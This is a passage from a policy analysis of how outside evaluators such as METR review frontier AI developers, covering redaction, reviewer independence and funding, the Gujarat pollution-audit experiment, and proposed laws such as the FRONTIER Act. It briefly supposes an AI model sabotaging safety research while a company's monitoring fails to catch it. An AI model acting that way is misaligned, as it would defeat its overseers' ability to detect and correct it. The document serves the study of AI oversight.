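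Five days later METR published a review under the older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change their conclusions. They had read the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

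Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They reviewed figures on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and Anthropic's own use of AI, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The work started two months before the October announcement, and its redaction terms covered any non-public information, while the announced terms covered only certain categories.

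The October reviewers published everything they wrote, even though they worked under a veto, while the November evaluators saw far more but lost much of their evidence to redaction. This is probably because the October reviewers had less to say that a rival would want to know. As evaluators see more, a redaction right that used to matter little may come to determine most of what the public reads.

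### Redaction statements and AEF-1

METR states at the top of a report what the company could remove and whether the removals mattered. Its agreement for the November work allowed it to say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Without such a statement, a reader could not tell whether the company had removed a server's name or the main reason for a conclusion.

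METR's statements about redactions have varied. For the four-company report, METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it. For the November assessment, it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

A weakness of redaction statements is that the reviewer decides which removals are important enough to mention. METR calls this a subjective judgement and says that a number of interesting details were removed from the four-company report without any note. Readers who would have weighed those details differently cannot know they existed. Listing every removal by topic, whether or not the reviewer thinks it important, would reduce the problem while revealing little confidential information.

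AEF-1, a standard from an association of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in this kind of work. A common minimum would be useful because each contract now sets its own terms. Within three weeks in the autumn of 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic under two sets of terms, and readers had to study the notes on each to learn what "independent" meant.

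### The case for secrecy

Secrecy about how to defeat a safeguard is easy to justify. Commercial secrecy is easier to doubt, but METR has supported it in particular cases. In the pilot, METR agreed that the technical details Anthropic had cut would plausibly benefit competitors. In March, it judged that releasing the five removed passages in full would harm the company somewhat without teaching the public much about the risk.

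Sharing secrets with evaluators also creates more places to steal them from. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Even so, attackers stole an access key for public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. A developer could still reasonably hesitate to give its training records to half a dozen such organisations.

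Anthropic gave a different reason for the November redactions, saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is both a commercial motive and a safety argument. If the danger is that AI improves faster than people can learn to control it, publishing what makes research faster would add to the danger. But nearly any detailed evidence about why one company's research has sped up would help another company speed up its own. A rule that removes whatever might help rivals will therefore remove much of the evidence on the question under review, whether reassuring or alarming, and the company that applies the rule gains commercially from it.

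Defenders of redaction can argue, probably correctly, that companies would show evaluators less of their most sensitive material if they could not protect their secrets. But reviewers do not always have to give up editorial independence to get access. METR said the four companies in its May report had given it both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements.

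### What a reader can infer from a verdict without its evidence

When a reviewer publishes a conclusion but withholds the grounds for it, readers learn what some informed people believe. How much they should trust that belief depends on the reviewers' skill and honesty, which they have to judge from other evidence, such as past verdicts. Little is lost if the hidden evidence is clear-cut, because any competent person would have reached the same conclusion. But METR wrote that much of the evidence in November had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Cotra's objection to opaque judgement is strongest in cases like this, because other experts could contribute the most.

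Publishing the evidence behind a verdict also lets readers update it when new information appears. Suppose someone discovers next year that one of Anthropic's internal measures had exaggerated the company's progress. Readers who knew how heavily METR had relied on that measure could correct the estimate themselves, but if all they had was "about twice as fast", they would have to wait for METR to say whether the discovery changes it.

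A verdict can still correct a false impression, as in the case of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was as consistent with a factor of 1.3 as with the company's best estimate. METR could correct the impression without publishing the whole private report.

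The case also suggests how to read a partly redacted review. The remaining evidence is what the company was willing to release, so it may favour the company even if every item is accurate. The reviewers based their conclusion on everything they saw. If the evidence and the conclusion seem to disagree, a reader who trusts the reviewers should give more weight to the conclusion, provided that the company left it unchanged, as Anthropic did in November.

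Vetoes and silent exits are harder to allow for, because they remove whole reviews. If 20 of 100 reviews find a serious flaw and companies block half of those 20, the public sees 90 reviews, of which 10 are adverse. Serious flaws then appear to affect one company report in nine instead of one in five, even though every published review is honest. If the public knows that all 100 reviews were under way, readers can see that ten are missing and draw their own conclusions about the companies concerned.

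Under the March and May terms, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews, but it let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports. Readers could therefore have noticed that a vetoed review never appeared. The four-company report allowed silent exit, which was designed to go unnoticed. The earlier arrangement protected readers better in this respect, even though it gave the company more formal power over the text. A public register that listed each review on the day it started would combine the advantages of both.

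Two other changes would make redacted verdicts easier to trust. A second team, with the same access and no part in the first team's work, could report whether it reached the same conclusion. Contracts could require companies to release commercially sensitive evidence after a fixed period, with a permanent exception for anything that would help an attacker. Facts about training that would help a rival today may be of little use to that rival in two years, but outsiders could still use them to check the reviewers' judgement.

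Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the institutions they oversee. American law keeps most of what bank examiners find at individual banks confidential. That can work because the examiners belong to agencies with the power to act on what they learn. METR has no such power over Anthropic and relies on how the public and officials respond to its reports, so it loses more through redaction than a bank examiner would. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators' access, funding and independence. The proposal could include a right for a public authority to read the unredacted evidence, so that someone able to act on it would at least see it.

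## Independence: who chooses and pays the reviewer

A reviewer who has seen the evidence and is allowed to publish it can still go easy on the company. She is independent to the extent that the company cannot reward her for a favorable verdict or punish her for a harsh one. A company can do either through the money it pays, its choice of the next reviewer, its power to withdraw access, and the personal and career ties between its staff and the reviewer's.

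### Four pressures on a reviewer

Each pressure needs its own test, because a reviewer can be free of one and still exposed to another. The test for money is how much of the reviewer's income comes from the company and whether the amount depends on the reviewer's conclusions. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular verdict, but they do little to reduce an evaluator's incentive to please the company in the hope of another contract.

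A company that chooses its own reviewers can bias the reviews even when someone else pays for them. Experts disagree in good faith about how dangerous AI is, so the company can invite only those who already think its approach is sound. Even if each reviewer wrote exactly what she believed, the published reviews would be more favorable than the average expert's opinion.

Access can influence an organisation as payment can if its research depends on seeing inside companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own minimum standard, cannot address this pressure. A reviewer may meet every condition for the current review and still worry whether the company will invite her back.

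Bak-Coleman also finds gaps in how AEF-1 treats careers. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the review, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team was working for both organizations. METR disclosed the talks in a list that Bak-Coleman cites, but readers of the team's report cannot tell which judgements that evaluator influenced, and so cannot discount them.

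Accenture's work for Anthropic combines several of these pressures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy and will fund its evaluation work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic concedes there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

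Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3 per cent to a yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the firm as a whole could afford to lose the contract. Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads the work for Accenture, would probably be hurt much more by losing it. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this standard may depend on whether the standard is applied to the whole firm or to the people doing the evaluation.

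### The argument against auditee-pays

Under an auditee-pays arrangement the same company controls both the money and the choice. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), warns that the current bills to license private verifiers would typically leave both powers with the developer. The argument against doing so has four premises:

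1. The company prefers a lenient review.
2. It can replace a reviewer who is too strict.
3. Reviewers know this and want the work.
4. Nobody detects leniency soon enough to make it costly.

If all four are true, reviews will become lenient even if no reviewer lies. Strict firms will lose clients to lenient ones, and new reviewers will learn what a normal report looks like from the firms that survive.

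The first premise has exceptions. For example, a careful company with sceptical customers would gain from hiring a reviewer known to be strict. But this exception mostly disappears if customers can't tell strict reviewers from lenient ones.

How easily a developer can replace or drop its reviewer depends on the market and the law. Few organisations can assess a frontier model today, so a good reviewer is hard to replace. But most review is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its reviewer can stop using one altogether. If the law required review and more accounting and consulting firms offered it, developers would have to keep a reviewer but could switch more easily.

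Reviewers almost certainly notice who hires them. A firm with hundreds of clients can survive offending one, but a specialist in frontier AI has perhaps six potential clients and could lose a sixth of its market by doing so.

The fourth premise causes the most trouble in AI because the worst outcomes are rare. If a company's models carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, a reviewer who wrongly calls that risk negligible has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe to contradict her. Factory pollution is much easier to measure, yet auditors still got away with false reports about it for years.

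### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, required factories with high pollution potential to undergo environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

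The safeguards did not work. Factories and auditors said in interviews that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The board believed the reports were inaccurate, and its review of them was little more than a formality.

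Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
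- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 per cent of readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, within a range of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

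Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. About 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, compared with only 19 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

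Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. But auditors were still not fully honest. For suspended particles, 39 per cent of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks at the same plants.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The firms had the same skills and habits in both settings, so the change must have come from the terms on which they worked, not from the new system attracting better auditors.

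The factories then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the board's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

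The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Pay may have mattered, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' earnings. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory could quietly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win business even with back-checks. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor would have to cut corners. This is a reason to be wary of proposals for AI that change only who pays.

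### From 473 factories to six developers

Central payment is the easiest arrangement to apply to frontier AI. The most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost several million dollars a year per developer, a small amount compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic alone expects to invest over five years. Someone outside the companies would have to set the fee, and it would have to be high enough to pay for careful work.

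Under random assignment, a reviewer can't win more work by being lenient, because her verdict has no effect on which company she reviews next. This holds even with only five reviewers. But in a pool that small, friendships and grudges will still form because the same people keep meeting. If assignments are redrawn each year, a reviewer has about a two-in-three chance of returning to the same developer within five years.

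A bigger obstacle to assigning reviewers at random is that their skills are not interchangeable. Any certified auditor in Gujarat could measure emissions from a boiler stack, but an expert on biological weapons cannot replace an expert on whether a model might deceive its developer. Reviewers would have to be drawn at random within each specialty, and some specialties may have only one or two qualified teams. Developers would also have legitimate security reasons to object to some reviewers, and could use those reasons to keep out a strict one.

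Back-checks would only partly work for AI safety reviews. Two people who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, but no instrument can measure whether the risk from a model is low, so a second team's disagreement would not show that the first team had been lenient. A second team can still check the facts behind the judgement by rerunning a test on a saved copy of the model, drawing its own sample of logs, or asking employees whether a summary of their views is accurate. METR checked a company in this way when it found that Anthropic had misreported one reply to its staff survey, and someone could do the same to check reviewers.

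The experiment also dealt with a simpler problem than AI reviewers face. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but often didn't do it, so better incentives were enough to improve their reports. A reviewer of frontier AI may be honest and hard-working and still be wrong. Truthful reports also wouldn't have reduced pollution if the board had ignored them. The board had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment, and no AI reviewer is backed by comparable enforcement.

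### Rating agencies and accountants

Credit ratings offer less clear-cut evidence on the same problem. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between good and bad borrowers cannot explain the pattern. If the same holds for AI, reviewers should publish both their fee for the review and how much other business they do with the company.

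The United States took a different route after Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that supervises auditors. It decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out, and companies still pay their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere, including this one, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

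The Act therefore shows what legislators will accept soon after an auditing scandal. They will increase supervision and limit what else auditors may sell to their clients, but still let companies choose and pay their auditors. The same outcome is the most likely one for AI, because supervision of reviewers threatens developers less than losing the power to choose them would. But the PCAOB can compare an audit with detailed accounting standards. A supervisor of AI reviewers could check whether they had kept records, disclosed conflicts and run the tests they described, but it would find it much harder to show that a reviewer had been too lenient in judging the risk of losing control of an AI system.

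### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it attacks | Main weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment from a pool | The company's power to replace a strict reviewer | Few qualified teams, and disputes over who belongs in the pool |
| Industry levy | The reviewer's need for any one company's money | Developers may press together for a small budget or mild reviewers |
| Donations | The reviewer's need for any company's money | Donors may have stakes in the industry, and can stop giving |
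| State funding | The reviewer's need for any company's money | Political pressure, and competition with companies for staff |
| Supervisor of auditors | The chance that leniency goes undetected | No agreed standard for the gravest risks |
| Cooling-off periods | The reviewer's hope of a job at the company | Few experts have never worked for a developer |
| Mandatory liability insurance | The reviewer's lack of any loss from being lenient | The worst losses would exceed what an insurer can pay |

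Funding reviews through a levy on developers and assigning reviewers from a pool work better together than either does alone. If developers pay into a common fund but still choose their reviewers, reviewers can still win work by being lenient. If reviewers are assigned but each developer pays its own, someone still has to set the fee, or developers will offer too little for careful work. The body that runs the fund and assigns reviewers should not answer to the developers, or they will collectively regain their influence over reviews.

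Donors and governments can have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A government may want its country's developers to beat foreign competitors, may quarrel with one of them, or may stop caring about evaluation. An evaluator with several kinds of funder is less vulnerable, because no single funder can close it by withdrawing money.

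Cooling-off periods bar a reviewer from working for a company for some time before or after reviewing it. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or head of finance worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Disclosure is a milder option for past jobs. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. By that standard, METR's May 2026 report on four developers should have disclosed that one contributor had recently worked at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says the report's AEF-1 checklist did not disclose this.

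A long ban on past employees serving as reviewers would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. The case for banning job talks with the company during a review is stronger, because the reviewer would only have to wait a few months. A reviewer who has already started such talks can leave the team.

Ties to a competitor may instead make a reviewer harsher. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a workable rule for such cases. When they write medical guidelines, a panellist with ties to a competing product may join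 the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers paid by the developer, because insurers would put their own capital behind their assessments of risk. The developer might still choose its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated a danger would charge too little and then have to pay for the harm.

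LawAI argues that insurance does most to improve safety where the insured has too little reason to be careful. A homeowner deciding what to spend on fire-resistant walls ignores the benefit to the neighbours. A company that insures the whole street would gain from every fire that does not spread, so it has more reason to insist on such walls. Like the homeowner, a developer whose mistakes would mostly hurt strangers has too little reason to spend on preventing them.

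CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot price the risk because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers in that market learned to price the risk without developing the means to verify their customers' security or doing much to reduce the risk.

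This evidence concerns businesses that use AI. A law that required a handful of developers to buy insurance could also give insurers a right to inspect them. Insurers would then need expert reviewers, whom they would choose and pay themselves. Review bodies would still have a role, and insurers would be better clients than developers because they would have good reason to want the truth.

Insurance works less well for the largest losses, which matter most. An insurer with $10 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Insurers are also tempted to ignore rare disasters, because one that does can charge less than its competitors for years before anything goes wrong. Insurance looks most useful for frequent, moderate harms such as data breaches and faulty agents, where claims would soon expose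 a careless assessment. For catastrophic risk, it would probably need a public inspector as well.

### METR as the hard case

METR takes no money from AI companies, which removes the financial pressure that most reforms address, but its position shows how much other pressures can matter. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. The essay responded to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just promised to embed evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

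Gyges objects mainly to METR's personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant would normally count as conflicted if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing, or if her managers had such a history with the client's managers. By that standard, METR would probably have to step aside from reviewing Anthropic.

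The second objection is that money reaches METR indirectly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR split off from. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along but admits having no proof.

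METR also accepts free use of models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Some of this use is necessary for the reviews, since nobody can test a model without running it. But METR says it also uses the free access for research and engineering. That part saves it money it would otherwise have to raise, and an unhappy company could take it away.

Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can remove METR at any time. The small staff limits what METR can find but does not make it less independent. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement puts direct pressure on METR, and funding METR through donations does not reduce that pressure.

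METR's published reply is its conflict-of-interest policy, which commits METR to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. The policy bans donations that employees of frontier developers give or direct, but as worded it does not mention investors, so it does not address the point about Coefficient Giving. Disclosure is valuable, and Gyges would have had a weaker case without METR's candour. But readers still cannot tell how much a friendship has affected a judgement.

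Anthropic's criteria are another partial answer, since refusing company cash helps METR meet the requirement of financial independence. Operational independence is harder for any embedded evaluator, because she works inside the company. METR has also described its role more modestly than Amodei did. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges blames METR for not correcting the comparison with bank supervisors, but that criticism applies more to Amodei, who made the comparison.

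METR's record suggests that it is not mainly trying to please Anthropic. In May it called the company's argument about automated research inadequate, and it also published the November estimate of the company's research speed.

METR has usually rejected part of Anthropic's reasoning while accepting that the risk is low. An honest reviewer would do this if the risk really is low, but so would a reviewer who was willing to criticise arguments but afraid to reach the one conclusion that could stop a launch. Readers also can't see what a reviewer left out or toned down. They know that METR reworded a criticism in March 2026 only because METR mentioned it.

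Gyges is right that METR would fail the standard for financial auditors, and that Anthropic should not present it as the equal of a bank supervisor. But METR has repeatedly found errors that Anthropic then corrected, and those corrections were valuable regardless of who METR's staff were friends with. METR's agreement that the risk is low deserves less weight than its specific criticisms, because the pressures on METR would lead it to agree even if the risk were not low.

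METR could do some things on its own. Gyges suggests that it hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. It could also bar anyone discussing a job with a company from reviewing that company. METR cannot remove Anthropic's power to end its access, but a contract could guarantee that access for several years, so that METR would not lose it in the second year because of a harsh report in the first.

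## Authority: what happens after a critical finding

A review body's authority depends on what its findings lead to and who decides whether that happens. A multi-year contract could protect METR's access after a harsh report, but it would not oblige Anthropic to act on the report. When METR concluded in May 2026 that Anthropic's evidence did not establish its claim of very low risk, the company was still free to carry on as before.

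### From private advice to veto

The weakest consequence of a critical finding is private advice to the company. This can be enough when the company wants to know about problems. For example, a question from METR led Anthropic to correct what it had said about pressure on a model's written reasoning. If the finding is published, customers, investors, journalists and officials may also react. Under a duty to reply, the company must also state in writing what it will do about the finding.

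The next possible consequence is that the company loses something valuable, such as a certificate or protection against lawsuits. It can still release its model if it accepts the loss. A delay prevents the release for a fixed period, and a veto prevents it until someone is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

In some schemes, the reviewer reports a danger and an official decides whether to stop the model. The power to dismiss the reviewer also matters, because a company that can replace a strict reviewer may escape the consequences of a critical finding altogether.

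| Scheme | Who appoints the reviewer | Who can dismiss it | Strongest consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Anthropic | Publication, with redactions |
| White House accord, a voluntary pledge by six companies | The company | The company | Advice to a committee of the company's board |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | The developer, from verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses | The developer; the department can revoke the licence | Usually a duty to reply; in an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model |
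| Connecticut's pilot | The company, from up to five verifiers that the state approves | The company | No certificate, and so less protection in court |
| California's SB 813, which failed | The developer, from organisations that the attorney general accredits | The developer | No shield against lawsuits |
| US government testing | The government | The government, though a company may decline to take part | Officially advice, but the government has other ways to block a model |
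| EU code of practice | The company | The company | A regulator may use the finding to fine the company or restrict the model |
| FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers | FINRA | FINRA | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the two-page text commits developers of frontier models to four layers of control:

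- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems

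The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They promised only that each company "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

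Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that misses the other deadlines faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it didn't receive its first report until 2028.

That report goes to the board committee. This is better than advising a safety team, because directors can overrule managers, and American directors who knowingly ignore a written warning risk lawsuits from shareholders. But directors' duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders, who may gain from an early launch. Neither the four commitments nor the December dates require the company to publish what the auditor finds. Unless the company chooses to publish the findings, outsiders will know that an auditor exists but not whether it objected.

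### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require "very large" developers to retain a licensed verifier. A developer is "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they had complied with their own safety frameworks.

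The bill defines acceptable risk, which verifiers need to judge whether safeguards are adequate. Safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. This standard is loose. A verifier who understands biological weapons may know little about the economic value of a new model, and two honest verifiers could reach very different estimates of both the benefits and the risk. A very useful model could also pass with dangers that would disqualify a less useful one.

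Suppose a verifier finds that a company's monitoring would miss a model sabotaging safety research. She must send her report to the company and to the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time, so the company cannot have it softened first. The company has 14 days to tell her what it has done or will do. She then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

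This procedure would solve some of the problems that METR has had with access and redaction. The verifier has a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company must describe and justify each redaction in the public version, and the Under Secretary can compare a disputed redaction with the full text. However, the bill doesn't require the company to publish the verifier's opinion of its reply, so readers could learn that she had criticised the monitoring but not whether she thought the reply was adequate.

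The bill also does not clearly require the company to fix the monitoring. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain a verifier, refusing access, failing to reply or misleading the government. A company that replied honestly that it disagreed would apparently avoid all of these penalties, although the department could later write regulations requiring some corrections.

If the verifier finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", she must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after a fresh finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary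 must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

These two procedures leave a wide gap. When a weakness is serious but not yet an imminent danger, the company only has to reply, even though that is often when it could fix the problem most cheaply. The bill could fill the gap by letting the Under Secretary set a deadline for fixing the weakness and forbid new releases until the company has done so.

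Another gap is that the verifier's duties and the Secretary's emergency power cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing, more of those models could fall outside the law.

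The bill also gives verifiers conflicting incentives. Developers choose their verifiers, and the section on verification does not stop them from replacing one for being too strict, so they would have the usual power of a paying client. But the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it assessed turn out to be inadequately protected. The verifier can avoid this only by showing that it identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not carry out.

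A verifier can therefore protect its licence by recommending a correction for every weakness it can imagine, and it faces no equivalent penalty for useless recommendations. The client's wish for a mild report counteracts the verifier's fear of losing its licence, but the result won't necessarily be accurate. A verifier could please the client and protect its licence by passing the company overall and attaching a hundred minor recommendations, which would make it hard for readers to tell which ones mattered.

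An American public company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days, and the former auditor provides a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. The same rule for AI verifiers would make it harder to dismiss a strict one quietly. The Under Secretary could also regularly use a power already in the bill to order a new assessment that reproduces or validates earlier findings. If she chose the cases at random and gave them to another verifier, this would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

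By September, the House had taken no action on the bill since referring it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Three other members of Congress published an outline for a different bill on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Even if the FRONTIER Act became law, the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier.

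### Certificates that help in court

American states have tried to give verifiers authority by attaching a legal benefit to their approval. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813 would have protected developers from tort liability (claims for compensation by people they had harmed) if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. The bill failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a weaker version that spring as a multi-year pilot, in which certification will help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

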